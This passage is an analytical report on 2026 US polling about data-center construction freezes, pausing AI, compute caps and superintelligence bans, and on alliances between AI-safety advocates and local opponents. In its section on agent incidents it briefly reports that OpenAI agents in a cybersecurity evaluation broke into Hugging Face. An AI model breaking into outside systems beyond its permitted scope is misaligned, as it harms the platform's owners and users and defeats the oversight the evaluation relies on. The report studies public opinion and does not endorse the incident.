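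Distance has a clear effect when a pollster varies it within one survey. Change Research asked the same voters about construction in the country, in their own community and on property near their homes, and support was lower for the two nearby options than for the country. The effect can disappear in comparisons between pollsters. In July, Politico found that 53 percent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 33 percent of Donald Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Annenberg asked about "their area" in June and July and found that 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans were opposed. Opposition was much lower in the Politico poll, even though three miles sounds closer than "their area." Differences in samples and answer choices seem to affect the results more than a few miles of distance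 do.

Two national polls published around June allow only a rough comparison of support for temporary and open-ended freezes. Milltown asked about a temporary halt and found 49 percent in favor and 16 percent against. Morning Consult set no time limit, asking whether the country should stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand or continue building them and increase electricity supply. In that poll, 45 percent chose stopping and 38 percent chose continuing, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026). Support was similar, but opposition was more than twice as high without a time limit, so a time limit may reassure people who would otherwise object. The difference is not all due to duration, though, because Milltown also offered a neutral answer, which 27 percent chose, and Morning Consult paired continued construction with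 more power.

Voters who want a 12-month study and voters who want a permanent ban can both say yes to Marquette's phrase "at least a year." The Sanders bill would have to keep the support of both groups, since its freeze has no end date.

### The reasons opponents give

Electricity costs are the most common complaint when pollsters supply a list. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March. Interviewers read three possible reasons to those who opposed an AI data center in their community and asked which applied. Respondents could choose more than one, and 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The list did not include worries about AI, pollution or lost farmland.

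Many people agree that electricity costs bother them when an interviewer suggests it, but far fewer bring up their bills unprompted. In an April web survey, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, about one in five mentioned the quality of life nearby, and a similar share mentioned economic costs. Higher utility bills in particular came up in 15 percent of answers, according to Pluribus News. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself.

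Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere has argued that electricity prices affect support for data centers less than they seem to. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey in which YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a data center would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life in the area. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones. When Ansolabehere accounted for their other expectations, that relationship shrank by about half, and quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

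"Quality of life" is so broad that it may partly restate the opinion it is supposed to explain. Someone who has already decided against a data center will naturally say it would make the area a worse place to live. The survey also came before most of the rise in opposition.

Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. National Security Institute researchers disagree in *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), based on a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. They concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judged a proposed data center by their opinion of the AI industry.

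Annenberg's surveys suggest that dislike of AI doesn't fully explain opposition to data centers. Opposition rose by 12 points while opinions of AI stayed flat. People who used AI many times a month were much less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, yet 60 percent of these heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. These findings would make sense if people are angrier at the companies than at the technology. In ARI's poll, 80 percent agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities when negotiating data centers.

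### Do people vote on it?

Estimates of how much data centers matter to voters depend even more on the question than estimates of opposition do. In a May survey of 1,000 registered voters, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked how important candidates' views on data centers would be to their vote, and 26 percent said "very" and 45 percent "somewhat." In August, Marquette asked Wisconsin voters which of ten issues mattered most. Inflation and the cost of living came first, with 43 percent, while 5 percent chose data centers and another 7 percent ranked them second.

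The second method is the better guide to how people vote, because voting requires weighing issues against each other, and people can call any number of issues important without doing that. But 5 percent can matter in a close election, especially if those voters would switch parties over the issue. Marquette's list also separates issues that voters may connect, so someone who blames a data center for her electric bill could reasonably answer "cost of living."

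In Politico's October poll, 41 percent of respondents said they would be less likely to support a Republican candidate who backed a nearby data center, and 39 percent said the same of a Democrat. In January, such candidates had gained slightly. Answers like these tend to overstate the effect, because the pollster has just told people the candidate's position and nothing else. In the actual campaign, 46 percent did not know where their own House candidate stood on the issue.

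Campaigns evidently thought the issue was worth spending money on. Politico, citing the tracking firm AdImpact, reported 579 advertisements about data centers in the most competitive House, Senate and governor's races. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80 percent of them.

Many respondents know little about data centers. In January, a quarter of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had heard nothing at all about them, and only a quarter had heard a lot. By June, most Americans still felt they didn't know a lot about them, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). Opposition is highest among adults under 30, at 70 percent in Annenberg's summer survey, but they vote less often than older adults. The most promising audience for a campaign is probably the much larger group worried about the cost of living, but their support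 would depend on whether they continue to blame data centers for high bills.

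## What do polls say about pausing AI or limiting training?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and about three in ten want companies to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Public support for a compute cap is much less clear, because pollsters have often asked about the pace of AI but hardly ever about limits on training.

The table runs from the most general question to the most specific. The counts are minimums, since other pollsters may have asked too.

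| Question | National polls since 2025 | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | At least five | 57–71% |
| Should development slow down or stop? | At least three | 66–77% |
| Should it pause until it is safe? | At least four | 21–68% |
| Should the law forbid superintelligence? | At least three | 30–82% |
| Should large training runs need a licence? | None of the same polls | No figure |
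| Should the law cap training computation? | One similar question, with no number | 20–48% |

Wording affects the results much more when the questions are more specific. The five polls on whether AI is developing too fast got results within 14 points of each other, but results on a pause or a ban on superintelligence differ by up to around 50 points.

### From "too fast" to "stop"

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, using a panel recruited at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Another 27 percent of adults thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

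Earlier polls got similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February, with 16 percent unsure. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people and found that 57 percent did, with 15 percent unsure. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters said the same about the use of AI.

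In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66 percent agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to a compilation by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The Quinnipiac University Poll published the most useful question on this topic on 30 September. It asked adults which of four options for American AI companies came closest to their own thinking. Slowing down was chosen by 47 percent, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The other 23 percent picked one of the two remaining options or gave no answer. In the same poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. At least 9 percent of adults therefore supported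 safety standards that might slow development without choosing "slow down" or "stop" in the first question.

### A pause, compared with what?

Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead of a stop. Support for a pause is much higher when people rate it by itself. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter on pausing training, published a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample supported both. These views are compatible if people imagine the pause coming first, but the survey doesn't show which they would choose if they could have only one.

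The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that favors more cautious AI development, did make people choose. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters about a law that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones. Developers could build them only after research had proved they would be safe. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results of two questions about this temporary ban:

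- When the alternative was no regulation of AI systems, 63 percent chose the ban, 17 percent chose no regulation and 19 percent were not sure.
- When the alternative was mandatory safety and security measures, 21 percent chose the ban, 66 percent chose the measures and 13 percent were not sure.

A voter who likes rules best, a ban second and no regulation least would give these answers, so they don't necessarily show confusion. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly interprets the 63 percent as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. But a campaign for a pause could lose two-thirds of its supporters once its opponents offered credible rules. Support for a ban on local data centers fell less in the same survey, from 57 to 38 percent, when AIPI offered rules for AI as the alternative, although such rules do nothing about noise or electricity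 bills.

Support also depends on the ban being temporary. In a poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, 30 percent preferred a ban to unregulated development and 34 percent preferred unregulated development (The Greek Courier, 2026). Searchlight seems to have asked about banning AI research outright. AIPI found more than twice as much support for a ban that would end once researchers had shown that more powerful systems were safe.

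### Superintelligence

In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at nearly every mental task. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent among Republicans.

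The question combined two demands, so the 68 percent doesn't measure support for either one alone. A voter who wanted to ban superintelligence but let other development continue had to accept or reject both.

Bryson Gillette asked separately about superhuman AI. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it, and the total rises to 64 percent with those who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Many more people agreed with AIPI's statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, with 82 percent agreeing and 8 percent disagreeing. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody presents the other side, and this one mentioned no downside. Still, the three results are consistent with most of the public wanting proof of control first and a minority wanting superhuman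 AI never to be built.

### Licences and caps

None of these polls included a question about whether a company should need a licence for a large training run. The closest questions are about approving a model before its release. In June 2026, AIPI found that 65 percent preferred a required government review, while 22 percent preferred a voluntary one. Under either kind of review, the company would already have trained the model. It could use the model internally during the review, and someone could steal it. People who want the government to test AI products therefore don't necessarily support licences for training.

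The closest question to a compute cap comes from an earlier AIPI survey of 1,228 people, conducted from 19 to 21 January 2025. It was about a temporary ban on building AI systems "larger than those currently in existence," according to the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*. When the alternative was no regulation, 48 percent chose the ban, 18 percent chose no regulation and 34 percent were not sure. When the alternative was safety mandates, 20 percent chose the ban, 58 percent chose the mandates and 22 percent were not sure.

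This resembles a cap set at the size of the largest existing model. But the question did not specify an amount of computation or define "larger", which could refer to the number of values inside the model or the FLOP used to train it. A third of respondents had no opinion even though the question had no technical terms. A question about 10^26 FLOP would probably lead more people to answer that they were unsure, if the poll offered that option.

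These polls therefore don't show whether the public supports or opposes a particular cap. Advocates can accurately cite the majority who want AI to slow down, and opponents the majority who prefer rules to a ban. Voters could see a cap that companies may exceed with a licence as either a safety rule or a ban on better AI, depending on who describes it to them first. It might do as well as the mandates did if they see it as a safety rule, but it might get support from about a fifth of them if they see it as a ban.

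### Do people make up their answers on the spot?

Pollsters have known for decades that some people will give an opinion on a law that does not exist. These respondents judge something familiar in the question instead, such as the word "safe" or "illegal." Their answers can be sincere and still change when the question is worded differently.

Between AIPI's surveys of January 2025 and June 2026, the share preferring the temporary ban to no regulation rose from 48 to 63 percent, while the share who were not sure fell from 34 to 19 percent. Changes to the survey, rather than firmer opinion, may explain part of this shift. AIPI replaced "larger" with "more powerful," which is easier to understand and more alarming. The second survey also covered likely voters and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and both changes would tend to reduce the number of unsure answers. Among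 people who picked a side, support for the ban rose only from 73 to 79 percent. When the alternative was safety rules, it hardly changed, from 26 to 24 percent.

Democrats also replaced Republicans as the party more likely to prefer the ban to safety mandates. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share preferring the ban fell from 25 percent to 18 percent among Republicans and rose from 16 percent to 26 percent among Democrats. Each party's sample was only a few hundred people, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. But the reversal is easier to explain if many people had no settled view and later adopted one from politicians they trusted.

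Bryson Gillette's survey has an even clearer sign that people improvised their answers. It tested respondents' knowledge of current AI and sorted them into three groups. In the least knowledgeable group, about 15 percent of the sample, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach to AI development. Yet 39 percent of the same group supported unrestricted development, making it one of the groups most likely to do so. Some of these people may have said yes to whatever the survey offered.

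In the most knowledgeable group, 79 percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent in the least knowledgeable, so ignorance does not explain the worry about AI. But the most knowledgeable group's favorite policy was regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and a pause was not among its top three. If voters learn more about AI, they may become more worried and more interested in alternatives to a pause.

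Pollsters can get more considered answers by explaining a policy and presenting both sides before asking for a view. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this with 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The survey asked about requiring AI programs to pass tests before banks, hospitals, employers and others use them for important decisions. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, and rated how convincing each was.

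In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), majorities found arguments on both sides of the tests convincing. The supporting arguments convinced between 77 and 84 percent of respondents, and the opposing ones between 59 and 69 percent. The argument that the government has a duty to prevent harm convinced 83 percent, and the reply that it should act only on clear evidence of a problem convinced 60 percent, so at least 43 percent must have found both convincing. At the end, 79 percent favored the tests and 20 percent opposed them. Experts from each side had reviewed the material for accuracy and balance.

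The survey is good evidence that support for testing can survive criticism. It doesn't show how many people changed their view because of the arguments, since they gave it only once, at the end. The proposal was also easy to understand because the survey compared it to testing new drugs. A similar survey on compute caps would first have to explain what a training run is and why its size might matter. That survey would be well worth doing, because a real campaign would have to explain the same things.

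A concrete example can also move opinion in an unexpected direction. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), an open-ended survey from that spring, people were skeptical of military AI in the abstract, but more supported than opposed it after reading that the American military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. Support for a cap could likewise change once people hear about a particular model it would prevent, especially one that could lead to new medicines.

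### The China argument

Support for caution on AI has held up fairly well when pollsters mention competition with China, which opponents of limits often raise. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored careful development and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In Searchlight's poll, roughly two-thirds wanted the government to regulate AI for safety and privacy even if this slowed the United States compared with China. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was a very or extremely important priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

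Some poll questions present caution as a way to beat China. In June 2024, AIPI asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be first. According to TIME, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans chose the careful approach. AIPI described this approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so even people mainly concerned about China had a reason to choose it.

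AIPI presented the opposing case more fairly in June 2026, when it asked about shared international safety standards for advanced AI. Respondents read that such agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions." Fifty-five percent supported the standards, 26 percent opposed them and 19 percent were not sure. Of the eight policies that AIPI asked people simply to support or oppose, this one had the lowest support and the highest opposition. The China argument may be one reason, but respondents also read a warning about foreign influence over American companies.

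A majority still supported the standards. However, standards shared with allies are much milder than a cap, and none of these pollsters asked whether American companies should stop larger training runs while Chinese companies continue theirs. An American cap would have that effect unless China adopted one too. Support for the nuclear freeze fell below a majority when pollsters asked about leaving the Soviets ahead, so the current polls probably overstate support for a US-only cap.

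### After the agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August account by the evaluator METR. In September, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." Common Dreams reported that several researchers at leading companies had backed him. Events like these could turn public opinion sharply against AI.

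Answers to the best repeated question changed little between March and September 2026. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53 percent said so. The share had risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

Polls on the pace of AI don't show rising concern either. The share saying "too fast" was 63 percent in Pew's February survey and 64 percent in AP-NORC's September survey, but 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent. Among people who gave a view, the share was 75 percent in Pew's survey and 65 percent in AP-NORC's. The pollsters used different wording, so this doesn't prove that people became less worried.

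Opinion about AI can change quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, though the latest survey was in June 2026, just before the break-in.

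The incidents may have affected how strongly people feel, which these questions don't measure well. In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. But 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. A compute cap mainly addresses what very powerful models might do, so campaigners for one may do better by talking about what criminals or hostile governments could do with those models. AIPI could learn more about the effect of the incidents by repeating its June questions on the temporary ban.

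### AI risk as a voting issue

AI has not been a top issue for many voters. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 likely voters from 19 to 20 July. Asked for their top issue, 28 percent chose threats to democracy, 27 percent the economy, 16 percent immigration and 13 percent healthcare. At most, the remaining 16 percent could have chosen AI, and the true figure is probably much lower.

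Other questions make AI sound more important. In AIPI's June survey, 74 percent expected it to become a bigger political issue, but people can expect that without planning to change their own vote. Public Citizen cites a poll in which 76 percent of voters, including 71 percent of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks. Like similar questions about data centers, this one probably overstates the effect on votes.

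Voters who care about AI may not know which party to choose. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Polls also differ on which age group is most concerned. AIPI found that 73 percent of likely voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among adults under 30 than among those over 60.

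Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of the magazine The Argument argue that the danger from AI will stay theoretical to voters until they see it affect their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will change that. Most people evidently didn't see the July break-in as such a crisis, perhaps because it did them no harm they could notice.

Leading Democrats seem to consider limits on AI itself riskier to support than construction freezes. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked possible presidential candidates in August about pausing AI. Rep. Ro Khanna of California said he supported a pause on data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data center bill but declined to comment on halting AI, even though polls had already found majorities for a pause.

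## Does opposition to data centers carry over to limits on AI?

A majority of Americans oppose data centers and a majority want limits on AI, so many hold both views. It is much less clear that one view leads to the other. The most useful figure would show whether people who want a construction freeze are more likely than everyone else to want a limit on training, but no pollster seems to have published it.

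The Annenberg Public Policy Center comes closest to answering this question, because it asked the same people about both subjects in its summer survey. Sixty-one percent opposed a local data center, and 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Those figures add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent of adults must hold both views. But even if the two views were unrelated, about 41 percent (0.61 × 0.68) would hold both. A large overlap therefore wouldn't show that people who dislike data centers are especially receptive to AI regulation.

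Many opponents of data centers are not pessimistic about AI. Even if all of the 39 percent who expected AI to be bad for the country opposed a local data center, they would make up less than two-thirds of opponents.

Regular users of AI oppose local data centers almost as often as nonusers do, but only 29 percent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 percent of nonusers. This difference in expectations remained when the researchers accounted for party, age, education, income and other traits. The results suggest that opposition to data centers does not come mostly from dislike of AI, since regular users would then be much more willing to accept one nearby. People who already like AI may use it more. But if using AI makes people like it more, support for limiting it could fall over time while opposition to data centers stays high.

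### What happens when AI is on the list?

Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, thinks many opponents of data centers have AI in mind. "What they oppose is AI," Vila said of people with no data center nearby (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*). Vila thinks they see stopping data centers as the way to stop AI.

The Milltown poll seems to support this. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did. Proximity is a weak predictor to compare against, though, because Pew found that it hardly affects people's opinions.

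Masley, who criticized the water statistics in *Empire of AI*, is very worried about advanced AI and would like the backlash to be about AI, but he concludes that it is mostly about data centers. By his reading, between 14 and 27 percent of opponents mentioned AI when Gallup asked them to write down their reasons. The range is wide because Gallup sorted these answers into two categories that may overlap.

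He also doubts that people are trying to punish technology companies, since Amazon's warehouses are popular and so are most of the companies building the largest data centers. Blue Rose Research also found these companies popular, with 76 percent of people viewing Amazon favorably and 21 percent unfavorably. But unfavorable views outnumbered favorable ones by 7 points for OpenAI and by 22 points for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People seem to view the companies they shop with differently from the ones they associate with AI.

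Whether a poll finds opposition to AI depends heavily on whether it offers AI as a reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) asked voters how concerned they were about six possible effects of data centers: higher bills, water use, noise, hidden subsidies and two versions of deals made without public input. Between 73 and 77 percent were concerned about each. Someone whose main worry was losing a job to AI had no way to say so. Polls like this can't show that concern about AI is rare, even when they show that local concerns are common.

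By contrast, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) included AI in its list of considerations. The survey asked 1,000 adults what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. The table compares this survey with other polls.

| Poll | What people did | How many brought up AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April | Opponents wrote their own reasons | 14–27% |
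| Verasight, May | Adults checked every item they would think about | 44% checked job losses from AI or automation; 37% checked AI making society worse |
| National Security Institute, June | Opponents rated the influence of five factors | Close to 80% said all five mattered, including AI development |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, July | Voters rated six local effects | AI was not an option |

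The National Security Institute's survey is especially useful because it includes both written answers and ratings of listed factors from the same people. Opponents wrote mostly about water, resources and the environment, but most agreed that AI development had influenced their judgment when the researchers listed it. The rating counted even a slight influence, so it probably exaggerates how much AI matters. Written answers are a better guide to what opponents will campaign about on their own, while checklists are a better guide to what they might accept from a campaigner.

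Jobs are the AI concern that ranks highest against local ones. Blue Rose Research showed people random pairs of concerns about data centers and asked them to pick the worse one. Higher utility costs won 64 percent of the time. The complaint that data centers don't create enough long-term jobs to replace those that AI eliminates won 58 percent of the time, ahead of air pollution at 51 percent. None of these lists mentioned people losing control of AI, which is what most advocates of a compute cap fear.

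### The case for an alliance

Some AI-safety advocates have allied with opponents of data centers. Humans First, a group launched in March 2026, organizes protests against data centers and has a conservative and a progressive wing. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches AI risks, "incubated" the group and gave it a loan, according to NBC News reporting cited in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

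Alex McCoy, who leads the progressive wing, argued for such alliances in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He said safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion, so they need allies who can bring voters. He described data centers, lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children as symptoms of one disease, a few billionaires gaining enormous power with no guardrails, and argued that people who worry about the symptoms can come to worry about the disease. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about human extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

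A strong argument for construction freezes is that they have drawn broader support than protests against the AI race. In March, a protest against the race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By June, more than 500 organizations had joined a call for a national construction freeze, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026). Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, helps coordinate that coalition, which includes health, faith and labor groups and has members in every state.

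These groups also have a demand that people already understand, so a safety group that joined them would not have to begin by explaining what a training run is. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that data centers are "a physical manifestation" of discontent with big technology companies and "very symbolic of everybody's issues with AI."

The Sanders bill gives safety advocates another reason to join opponents of data centers, because its freeze would last until Congress passed laws on AI. Companies that wanted to build again would need AI legislation, so at least some of them might stop fighting it. Opponents of data centers could therefore help AI legislation pass even if they cared only about their electric bills. Some organizations already support the bill out of concern about both data centers and AI. The American Association of University Professors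 endorsed it to protect "local communities and humanity," and so did National Nurses United, a union.

### The case against

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks safety advocates should stay out of a popular movement against AI. In *Press Play To Continue*, he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics." He told Transformer that a popular movement would try to address everyone's concerns and end up dropping extinction risk. He also thinks the field's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

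His worry about priorities has some support. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. But Transformer used the same result to argue for an alliance, since an issue that ranks last may never reach Congress on its own. McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever has organized by then will influence the law. That argument assumes that a few safety groups could influence a coalition of hundreds of organizations, most of which joined for other reasons.

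The coalition could also break up. Dana Fisher of American University told Spotlight PA (2026) that the rising cost of living has made people of all political views wary of data centers that might raise their bills. Lower bills or payments to residents could satisfy those people, leaving a much smaller group that objects to AI itself.

In a separate essay on AI safety, Masley raises more practical objections. Companies usually respond to local opposition by building somewhere else, so a freeze in one county or state barely slows AI. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. The most advanced training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Freezes would therefore mostly make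 AI products slower and more expensive for the public, without stopping the training he worries about.

Masley has three other concerns. Voters may think a politician who supports a freeze has been tough on AI, and so press less for laws about the models. Pushing construction abroad or into many smaller buildings would make it harder for the US government to know where companies are training powerful systems. Safety advocates already ask people to believe startling things about the future, so repeating false statistics about water would badly damage their credibility. He says he knows of no safety group that does this. An alliance wouldn't require it, but outsiders might still blame safety groups for what their allies say.

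Supporters of a national freeze accept part of Masley's argument. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, agrees that developers move to districts with weaker protections, and mentions a project that crossed a state line after opposition in Memphis. It presents this as a reason for Congress to act. Masley concedes that a national freeze with strict export controls might be good policy. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether local campaigns are likely to produce such a law.

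Some critics on the left also object to the alliance. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that doesn't give the public control over how AI develops. Schneier, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, wants disputes over data centers to be about corporate power and dismisses "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence." Safety advocates who joined a campaign on those terms would have to keep quiet about their reason for joining.

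An alliance can damage the other partner's credibility too. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, attacked Humans First as a group that presents itself as populist but has organizers from the left, including one who had worked on climate campaigns. The New Republic defended the alliance as ordinary coalition-building. Republican voters who trust the conservative wing might still be put off, and a bipartisan freeze would need their support most.

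### What did candidates talk about in 2026?

Both parties' ads about data centers mostly argued that the facilities get too many tax breaks and raise electric bills. From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers, split almost evenly between the parties, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). An ad for David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor of Wisconsin, promised to "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket." In Florida, the Republican nominee, Byron Donalds, promised to protect families from higher utility rates.

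About $32 million of this spending went to governors' races, compared with $5.3 million for Senate races. That split makes sense for a campaign about construction, but it means voters heard the most about data centers from candidates who would not vote on a national compute cap.

Candidates' own posts had a similar focus. A Washington Post study covering 2024 to 2026, described by Brookings, found that candidates went from mostly praising data centers to criticizing them over electricity, land, water and a lack of jobs.

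Candidates who wanted a freeze did not always connect it to AI's dangers. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, proposed halting construction until the state passed a law, and cited the "accelerating pace of data center expansion," according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that candidates in both parties wanted AI companies to offset their electricity use, but few supported a pause or ban.

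Some politicians did bring up AI itself. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, complained that data centers raise bills "just so some chatbot can corrupt some 13 year old kid," as quoted in Energy Central's *New York lawmakers propose a 3-year pause on new data centers*. Ocasio-Cortez blamed AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in one year when she and Sanders presented their bill, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. Sanders spoke about the danger to humanity more than most, but Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* notes that one of his statements covered the environment and electricity costs, then jobs, before it mentioned AI safety. That order could mean that safety matters least to him, or that he thinks the other reasons are more persuasive.

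Campaign groups were also divided. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that more than 200 organizations had asked Congress for a national freeze in December 2025, citing electricity bills and the climate. Sanders was the first lawmaker to support them, and his bill added the conditions about AI. This is the best example so far of a local grievance leading to a demand for AI legislation, though it depended on a politician who already cared about both issues.

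When Humans First announced a national day of protest for 18 July, its chair, the former Tea Party organizer Amy Kremer, objected both to data centers and to "the dangerous AI systems being built within them," according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). At the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, people chanted "We want water, not AI!", The New Republic reported.

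In May, the group had also published an open letter thanking President Trump for considering an order to vet potentially dangerous AI models. But a preview version of its website describes Humans First as "pro-innovation" and says it defends each community's right to refuse a data center but does not support a national freeze. An AI-safety organization therefore helped create a protest group that favors local refusals, which do little to slow AI, over a national freeze, which might slow it.

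Candidates may have missed an opportunity by saying so little about AI itself. In a March report, Blue Rose Research tested messages for candidates for governor. A promise to keep people in charge of important decisions about healthcare, jobs and legal rights raised support by 1.9 points and did better than about 95 percent of the messages it was compared with. Two messages attacking data centers raised support by 0.6 points each and did worse than about 70 percent. One of these also attacked Trump by name, which probably reduced its appeal to Republicans. The successful message was about how people use AI, so its result doesn't show that voters would respond as well to a limit on training.

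## What have construction freezes won at the ballot and in law?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and 40 went against the industry. Opponents have won much less above the local level. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide freeze, New York's governor imposed a limited one by executive order, and the Sanders bill is still in committee.

### The 41 local measures

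*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states, which matches Ballotpedia's. The table groups the measures as Bonatesta (2026) does in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
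| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
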